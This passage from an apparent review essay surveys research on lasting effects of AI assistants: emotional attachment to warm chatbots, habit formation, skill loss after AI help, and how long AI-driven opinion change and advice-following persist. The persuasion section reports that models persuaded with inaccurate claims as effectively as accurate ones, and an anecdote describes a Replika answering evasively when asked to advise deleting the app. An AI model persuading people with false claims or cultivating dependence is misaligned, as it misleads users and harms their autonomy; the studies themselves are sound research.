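The researchers also looked at how much each participant's liking and wanting of the model changed over time. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%, while 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. But the classification uses only the direction of each trend, however slight. About 68% of participants wanted the model more over time, and 41% liked it less. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by chance, so the observed 23% doesn't point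 to a distinct group of people becoming dependent.

The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person will want the model more while liking it less. The figure is one in 11 when people who discuss emotional matters with a warm model are compared with people who discuss politics with a cold one.

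Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5. It was lower at λ = 1, where some people may have been put off by the model's claims to have feelings. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on this scale, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

At the end of the month, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. They earned a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than the rest (66 compared with 36).

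Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes. In a parallel study, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session before making the same choice. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the difference between 28% and 44% only roughly indicates the effect of a month of conversations.

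### What memory changed and what warmth imitated

Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the model, or on their emotional and social health after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null, with improvements on some measures of the relationship. Participants whose model had memory rated it 3 points closer to a friend than those whose model did not, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. They also rated AI 4.5 points higher on how conscious it seemed.

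Warmth had much larger effects on the same two questions, 14.5 and 11 points. So a provider that wants users to see its assistant less as a friend would probably achieve more by making it less warm than by removing its memory, at least over a month.

Most participants could tell whether their model had memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, participants whose model had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, and those whose model had none gave 33. Among the models without memory, the warm ones scored 13.2 points higher than the cold ones, so warmth alone had about a quarter of the effect of real memory.

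The researchers suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory added so little, but it can only be part of the explanation. People whose assistant had no memory still felt much less remembered than those whose assistant did, yet their sadness at parting also grew. Many of them may not have needed to feel remembered for that to happen.

Participants' views of how far the model was a tool or a friend settled within about a week and then stayed stable. The five-day DeepMind trial may therefore have covered the period of fastest change. If closeness kept rising at 0.15 points per session, an average participant would reach the top of the scale after about four working weeks, so the rise must eventually slow. Neither trial is long enough to show where closeness would level off for a user like the manager.

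### Why a bond can grow on one side

Social penetration theory holds that friends become closer as they tell each other more, and more personal, things. A system that forgets can support the user's side of this process, because she remembers what she confided and how the system responded. Skjuve and others interviewed Replika users and found that self-disclosure and a sense of being accepted and understood were part of the developing relationship, according to the summary in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026).

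The trials give this explanation mixed support. In the DeepMind trial, closeness and disclosure rose together, but memory increased disclosures without detectably increasing closeness. In the UK trial, people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the model more than people who discussed political ones, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points over the month.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, points the other way. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They gave some participants a personal question each day, gave others a non-personal one, and let the rest choose what to talk about. At equal daily use, people given personal questions ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose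 their own topics. Being free to choose the topic may affect dependence more than how personal the topic is.

Warmth is a stronger candidate because the UK researchers varied it directly, and it raised every weekly measure of attachment. An older, month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, described in *Before Bringing It Up*, also supports it. In that study, a computer agent's deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked it, trusted it and wanted to continue.

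The MIT and OpenAI trial also complicates this. Some participants used text, and others used an assistant with a neutral or more expressive voice. At equal daily use, people who used the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed. But they also used the assistant for longer (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), and longer use was associated with more dependence, so it isn't clear whether the expressive voice reduced dependence overall.

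The link between longer use and dependence is also hard to interpret, because people chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming dependent may have talked more as a result. Dependence was low for most participants, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, but a group with a low average can still include a few very attached people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same trial and an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, reports that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

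Simple familiarity may also make a chatbot more comfortable to use. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day trial of PAIR, a companion agent for emotional support. Participants used PAIR about as often at the end as at the start, but their opening accounts of what was troubling them became 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter by the end. PAIR's average helpfulness rating still rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

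Participants had learned how PAIR tended to respond and adjusted what they wrote and expected. Users can also learn this about a system that forgets them. But PAIR kept information between sessions, so some messages may have become shorter because people no longer had to repeat themselves.

### Taking attachment to a new chatbot

People attached to one AI companion may transfer some of that attachment to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI to chat with a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. The researchers gave the chatbot a short instruction to act as a companion and listen, but no personality or other features to encourage attachment.

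At the first meeting, the new chatbot had no information about its users, but how people felt about their own companion still predicted how they felt about the new one. Average attachment to the new chatbot was only 0.3 points lower than to their own companion on a seven-point scale, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap widened to 0.8 points in the second week, then narrowed to 0.4 and 0.2.

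The first meeting is good evidence that the user carries the continuity, though part of the match between ratings may come from how people use rating scales. Someone who rates one chatbot highly is likely to rate the next one highly too.

The later recovery in ratings is weaker evidence because the chatbot had access to its earlier conversations with each person from the second week, and the study had no group without this memory. Only 84 of the 110 users were left by the fourth week, and the users who dropped out may also have been those who disliked the chatbot. Memory did not prevent the dip in the second week, but it may have helped the ratings recover.

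Some feelings transferred less well. In the fourth week, users still rated the new chatbot 0.8 points lower than their own companion on how special and irreplaceable it was, and 0.6 points lower on how troubled they would be to lose it. Users may therefore easily carry a readiness to bond from one product to another, but not the sense that a companion is irreplaceable. This would fit the grief some users report when a company changes a product.

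### How large an effect the trials could have missed

Akbulut and colleagues did not detect an effect of memory, but their study does not show that there is none. They planned for 380 people per group, which would have given them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.30, but ended up with about 330. They could easily have missed a smaller effect. Judging by the published standard error, memory could plausibly change the growth in closeness by anywhere from −0.03 to +0.09 points per session. With memory, closeness could therefore grow anywhere from 20% more slowly to 60% faster than without it.

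The trial is thus good evidence that closeness can grow without memory, but much weaker evidence that memory makes no difference. Turning memory off is unlikely to prevent attachment, but it might slow it down.

The benefits of memory may also take longer to appear. After two or three conversations a chatbot has little to remember, whereas a companion with a year of notes could bring up a bereavement or an old joke. Participants in the UK trial talked to the model for at most about three and a half hours over the month. The heavy users in the survey by Manoli and colleagues spent nearly that long with their chatbots every week.

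In both trials, the researchers also paid people to come back, at $20 an hour in the DeepMind trial and £12 an hour in the UK one. Outside a study, a person who finds a forgetful chatbot disappointing can leave, and memory may matter most at that point. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave participants a daily task of either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group said they had played the games again. Only 6 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered were still using it.

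Those figures show that steady attendance during a study is a poor guide to what people will do afterwards. People may still have felt attached, since someone can miss a chatbot without going back to it. An attachment that grows only while a researcher pays for each session would matter much less than one that brings people back without being paid.

### Users who value being remembered

People who choose a companion app may care more about memory than people who sign up for a study. Replika keeps a record of past conversations, which Manoli and colleagues describe as one of the features that maintain the relationship. A 40-year-old woman told them that she regularly backs up her Replika's chats because she sees this as part of what she owes a partner who can't do it alone. If her Replika forgot everything, she might not consider it the same companion.

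A trial that turned off memory for users like her could find a much larger effect than the trials with paid volunteers. But it would measure the effect of losing a memory that a relationship already depends on, which may hurt more than using an assistant that never had one, like the manager's.

Some users also want their companion to forget. Another woman, aged 50, asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. She experienced this as a break-up and was heartbroken. She later erased the exchange from its memory but could still describe it to the interviewers.

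## Habit and skill loss in people who work with AI

Habits and skill loss can also carry over from one session to the next, even in users who aren't attached to the assistant. By day 250, the contracts manager opens the assistant out of habit, and she may be getting worse at writing the difficult letters she now leaves to it.

### How opening the assistant becomes automatic

A habit links a situation to an action. Psychologists often describe it as a cue, an action and a reward. For the manager, the cue is a letter from a subcontractor, the action is opening the assistant, and the reward is a usable answer within a minute. At first she has to think of the assistant and decide whether to try it. Each time this goes well, the link between the letter and opening the assistant gets stronger, until she does it with little thought or effort, which psychologists call automaticity.

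Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, followed 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, as they tried to form a habit. Each chose a healthy action, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner, and tried to do it in the same situation every day for 84 days. They also rated how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, 39 had ratings that closely followed a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

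automaticity on day *x* = *a* − *b* e<sup>−*cx*</sup>

Here *a* is the level where the curve flattens, *b* is the distance from the starting level to *a*, and *c* sets the speed. With the median values for these 39 people (35, 30 and 0.042), automaticity starts at 5 and reaches about 15 after ten days, 26 after thirty and 33 after 66. A carry-over that loses about 4% of its total each day follows a curve of the same shape, so a habit of this kind builds up only to a ceiling.

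Participants took a median of 66 days to come within 5% of the ceiling, with a range from 18 to 254. The longer times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days. If each working day counts as one repetition, the manager's habit would be almost fully formed after about three months at the median pace, or slightly more than her whole year at the slowest.

Later research has found broadly similar results. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits, four of which reported how long the habits took to form. The median times were 59 and 66 days, the averages ranged from about three to five months, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one of the four studies, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Most of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias.

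Habits also survive short gaps. When Lally's volunteers missed a day, their automaticity fell by only 0.29 points on average, and it recovered once they resumed. An earlier study of exercise, which Lally and colleagues discuss, suggests that missing a whole week does more harm. A one-day outage would therefore do little to the manager's habit, but a two-week holiday might weaken it.

The importance of reward is less clear. In older behaviourist theory, repetition builds a habit only when a reward follows. Lally and colleagues gave no reward for each repetition, but their volunteers had chosen actions they wanted to adopt, and these were probably rewarding in themselves. An assistant that usually gives quick, useful answers would meet the behaviourist condition anyway.

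A bigger difficulty is that working with an assistant is much more complex than drinking a glass of water. The manager has to describe her problem and judge the answer, and complex actions may never become as automatic as simple ones. Opening a chat window, however, is about as simple as pouring water. The research therefore gives good reason to think she could come to open the assistant automatically, but much less to think she could describe problems and judge answers that way.

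### Habit in AI users

Studies of AI users more often measure how frequently people use chatbots than how automatic that use has become. *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) reports that 61.3% of its sample of 222 young adults used AI chatbots at least four days a week. Frequency is a poor measure of automaticity, because someone can use a chatbot every day and still decide each time whether it is worth using.

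*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives some evidence about rewards. Its 36 undergraduate participants donated 10,536 messages they had exchanged with ChatGPT over more than a year. Structured tasks, such as writing code or answering multiple-choice questions, predicted continued use, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT became part of students' routines when it reliably gave them what they wanted.

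The strongest predictor of increased use was an apology from ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a failure and repairs it. But apologies often follow complaints, and a student who bothers to complain may already intend to keep using ChatGPT.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examines how young adults perceive dependence on chatbots. Dependent users reported more frequent use, and people around them noticed that they turned to a chatbot for every question, whether or not it suited the task. In Lally's study, a specific situation triggered a specific action. People who use a chatbot for everything may have formed many such links, or may have adopted a rule of asking the chatbot first.

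Researchers can tell a habit from a rule by changing the routine and seeing whether people keep following the old one. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* describes an experiment in which people learned a routine involving covers on their keys, and the researchers later switched the routine. The researchers tracked time, effort, attention and mistakes, and concluded that three weeks of learning had already produced strong habits. A similar experiment with AI users could involve moving the assistant's icon, or giving them a better tool for one task, and counting how often they still went to the old location or opened the old tool.

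### Four days without language models

Taking a tool away also shows how much people rely on it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ. They had to write at least five diary entries a day, recording when they felt the urge to use a model, and were interviewed afterwards. They wrote 200 entries in total, exactly the required minimum, so the count does not measure how often they felt the urge.

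Some participants put tasks off until the study ended or gave them up. They often underestimated how long work would take without a model, and found it tiring to think of search terms. One graduate student, who always had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, decided that her English didn't have to be perfect that week. Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help, though two who did found people more helpful than a model.

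Much of this would be sensible behaviour for anyone who expected a faster tool back in four days. Other remarks were about ability. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate who had never done a coding task without ChatGPT doubted that she could, but she had never learned the skill, so this was not a case of skill loss. She also said that she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study may have missed some situations in which people most need the tool.

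Oh and colleagues argue that language models have become part of the infrastructure of work. They interpret the delays as a sign that people have reorganised their work around instant help, not as evidence that their skills have declined. Other people also put pressure on users to use models, including a professor who told one student to use one to get paperwork over with.

This explains the delays well, but not the developer's trouble with bugs. All ten participants said using language models had impeded their skills. They also noticed benefits from working without the models, such as understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own. The researchers had selected people who used language models often and depended on them, so the study shows what withdrawal can be like but not how common these reactions are.

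### Developers who avoid working without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, encountered a similar reluctance while trying to measure something else. In its first experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

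In February 2026 METR announced that the new results were unreliable, mainly because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

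These developers may simply have preferred a better tool. In the raw results, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, although both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers kept the tasks they expected AI to help with most out of the study. Those expectations seem to have had some basis, since the blogger TFD estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

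People can still overestimate the benefit. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A developer who avoids working without AI may therefore be making a sensible choice based on too high an estimate of how much AI helps.

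Pay is another possible explanation, because METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. If this developer values an hour at $100, spending 18 extra hours on such a task would leave them $900 better off at the old rate but $900 worse off at the new one. The pay cut alone could make such a developer start holding tasks back, with no change in habits or skills.

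METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and nothing in the results suggests that they could no longer program without AI. But the developer who avoided the twenty-hour tasks said that not being allowed to use AI would feel "so painful". People can therefore find it burdensome and unpleasant to work without a tool while they are still able to do so.

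### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A sudden ban affects everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer to go without AI. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. ChatGPT was only four months old, so the ban shows what happened when early users lost an early version of the tool, and it is now mostly of historical interest.

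Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records for more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They reported that output in Italy fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day, about 2.4% of these users published a release, so a 50% fall is a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in total activity or in two broader measures of output. They suggested that programmers had lost time setting up tools to get round the ban, as interest in these tools rose.

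Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. Experienced programmers showed no systematic change overall, only small decreases in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, and the quality of their work improved, possibly because they were no longer losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in 2023.

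The two analyses differ mainly because the first relied on a rare event, while the second measured a wider range of work by many more people, so the 50% figure is not a good estimate of how much programmers' total output fell. Programmers in Italy could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, so neither analysis measured the effect of losing AI altogether.

A study of a few days may also miss much of the ban's effect, because programming goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Beyond Code*, which studied the whole four-week ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. They compared Italy with France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 programmers, and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban. But they also found that beginners had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT,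 which is hard to reconcile with beginners producing more as soon as the ban began.

A fall of 6.4% after the ban could mean that programmers had lost a useful tool, needed time to adjust, or had become less skilled. The fall alone doesn't show which explanation is right. An experiment can better distinguish between them by comparing people who have just used AI with similar people who have practised without it.

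### What people miss when AI does the practice

Many skills fade without practice. Trattner cites research on pilots in automated cockpits, whose rarely practised skills deteriorate, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. Similarly, a manager who has an AI assistant draft a letter misses the practice of writing it. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to an external aid. Offloading does no harm if the skill no longer matters, but it may cause an expert's skill to fade or keep a beginner from acquiring one.

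In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the short-term effect in three experiments with 1,222 people. In each, some participants practised with an AI assistant and the others without one. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

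| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with an assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who practised alone (26%) and 6 of the 191 who had AI (3%). It therefore probably removed many of the weakest people from the group that practised alone but left similar people in the AI group. In the extreme case where everyone excluded would have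 solved none of the final problems, including them would have brought both groups' averages to about 55%.

Liu and colleagues noted this flaw and corrected it in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy problems before the practice and used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed similar shares of both groups. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions during practice and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

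The third experiment used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, a US university admissions test. The gap was 13 points, and people who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that brief AI help can make people do worse immediately afterwards, though the second suggests that the effect on fractions is small.

All three experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people as soon as they lost the assistant, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until a later session. Some participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, or because working through fractions had come to seem slow. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take.

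### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second experiment, the AI group's later performance varied with how they had used the assistant. Most of the group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Another 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76%, almost the same as the group that practised alone. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant, and they solved 89%.

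The participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results do not establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. The people who said they had not used it did better than the group with no assistant, 89% compared with 77%. They can hardly have learned fractions from an assistant they did not use, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated, although the groups' scores on the three easy problems at the start did not differ significantly.

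In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment on 704 people practising fractions with an AI assistant. The assistant gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants received feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about half.

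The researchers also tried a points scheme. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no help or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that the scheme changed people's requests or their test results. The feedback may also have helped in other ways, such as by making people concentrate harder. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence against asking for answers than a comparison of people who chose to ask for different things.

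In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could pay points for AI help that revealed part of a solution. People offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those offered expensive help. By the end, people with no AI were correctly placing 1.95 more objects a minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for those with expensive help and 1.32 more for those with cheap help. The evidence for these differences is weak, and accuracy in the final period was about the same in all three groups.

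Every group improved, so people who could get help easily may have learned less, but they did not lose a skill. Among people with similar initial ability who spent a similar share of their time working alone, the number of requests for help did not predict how much they learned. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. This suggests that the manager could consult the assistant often and lose little practice if she attempted each letter first.

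People may not notice how much they are failing to learn. Wu and colleagues found that performance with AI overstated how well people would do later without it. After a year of good letters, the manager could overestimate how well she drafts on her own.

### Whether the effect lasts

Evidence covering months of use is less clear. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and others on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the result depends on how well they accounted for other differences between students who adopted AI earlier and later.

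*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who used AI more than a few times a week were over-represented among those who struggled with a Connect Four puzzle after losing access to their assistant. Long use may have weakened their ability to work alone, but people who find such problems hard may also use AI more. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

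The best-known study of experienced professionals is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and others studied 19 doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

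This result is consistent with lost skill, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two sets of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor is likely to find, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The doctors may also have got used to the AI's help and paid less attention when it was off, which would be a change in behaviour and not necessarily a loss of skill.

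In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such decline (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors showed no detectable gain or loss of skill.

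The Norwegian result is evidence against a large loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, but its own interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps it. The studies counted different kinds of growth, and six experienced doctors is a very small sample. AI also didn't detectably improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

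### Gains that survive without AI

Some people keep part of what they gain from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose in a reply to their boss, some with an AI assistant and others alone. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83.

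Immediately afterwards, everyone answered further questions without AI. People who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, while the difference for more educated participants was small and not statistically significant. Among people who had used AI heavily, those who put sustained effort into the task did much better on these questions.

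This experiment tested something different from Liu's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems, which they could solve only if they had learned a method. Cruces and colleagues asked people to explain the root cause of the problem they had just worked on and to recall details about it. An assistant can help someone understand one problem without making them better at solving the next. Participants in Argentina also had more reason to keep trying once the AI was gone, because they could earn more by doing well, while Liu's received fixed pay.

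Similarly, the manager could finish a session understanding one contract well but be no better at reading the next. The Argentine results do show that AI help need not leave people worse off, even right after they lose it.

Other studies also suggest that AI can help people learn. Bonabi and colleagues estimated that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' skill acquisition by 8.4%, measured by their use of new programming languages. The programmers may still have needed ChatGPT to use those languages. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of six doctors in which those who had trained with AI later did better at colonoscopies on their own.

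Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programming studies which found that AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning. They also describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which unrestricted ChatGPT lowered high-school students' later mathematics exam marks, while a version designed to withhold full solutions prevented the loss. Harm seems most likely when people are learning something new and let the assistant do the part they need to practise.

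### Preference, habit and inability

Someone who uses AI for every letter may prefer it as a better tool, may be acting out of habit, or may no longer be able to write a letter alone. Researchers need a different test for each explanation.

If the manager uses the assistant out of preference, because it saves time, she should stop using it for short letters that she can write faster herself. A habit should depend less on whether the assistant saves time, so she would open it for the short letters too, but might stop if she moved to a new office or a computer without its icon. To test whether she is unable to write letters without the assistant, her employer would have to give her enough time and a good reason to try, since otherwise she might just be unwilling.

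Trattner distinguishes between the immediate effect of losing a tool and the effect of past use on what a person can do later. Suppose a difficult letter takes the manager 20 minutes with the assistant. Without it, the letter would have taken her 60 minutes on day 1 and takes her 80 on day 250. Losing the assistant on day 250 adds an hour per letter, but 40 minutes of that is time the assistant was already saving her on day 1. Only the other 20 minutes can reflect lost skill. Someone who looked only at the outage would attribute the whole hour to dependence.

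The manager can make this comparison only if she knows how long the letters took her before she used the assistant. Few people record this, and a beginner who has always used AI has no earlier time to record. The best comparison for a beginner is with similar people who learned without AI. A few weeks of practice would also help to show whether each of them has the skill. If the manager gets back to 60 minutes after a handful of letters, she was only out of practice. A beginner who still can't write the letter after those weeks may need to learn the skill from the start.

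## Opinions and biases that outlast a conversation

Trust and habit concern the assistant itself, but an opinion formed while using it can last after the user loses interest in the assistant. The contracts manager would still think the penalty clause unfair if she cancelled her subscription, and she could pass that view on to colleagues who have never used an assistant. Researchers can learn how long such opinions last only by questioning people again after they no longer have the AI. In trials where researchers did this, anywhere from almost none to all of the effect remained.

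### Political views after one month and after ten

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked UK adults to rate their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, discuss the issue with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than reading a message it had written, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points. When the researchers surveyed people again a month later in one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about 4 points.

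*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in text conversations about ten UK policy questions. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversation (the median was ten). AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original.

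A change of opinion that lasts for months is unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers, but it may still rest on false claims. The models made far more factual claims per conversation than the humans did, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

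Earlier findings were mixed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and that the reduction persisted two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported an effect of only 0.8% a week after spoken conversations about hypothetical party preferences. Many people have settled party loyalties but have thought little about a particular policy, which may account for some of the difference.

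Persuasion by people also fades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot that argued for immigration with a video of a human advocate, and 3,412 people answered a second survey five weeks later. The researchers could not distinguish the chatbot's effect from the video's, and the video's effect seems to have shrunk by a little under half in that time.

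### Advice that people say they followed

Many users ask an assistant what to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

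The control group's figure is high because the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies. The 16-point gap therefore compares two kinds of advice and doesn't measure how much people would have done without any. All of these figures are also self-reported, so someone who was already planning to see a doctor may count the visit as following advice.

Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the rate was also above 60% for advice with serious or irreversible consequences. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the overall rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%, so a chatbot that starts with no information about someone can still influence what they do weeks later.

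The conversations had a much shorter effect on mood. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A user could still act on a conversation after it has stopped affecting her mood.

### Errors learned from a biased assistant

An assistant can also teach people to make a particular mistake without arguing for it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. A simulated AI gave one group its recommendation for each image. It was right on 50 of the 60 images but always wrong on the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

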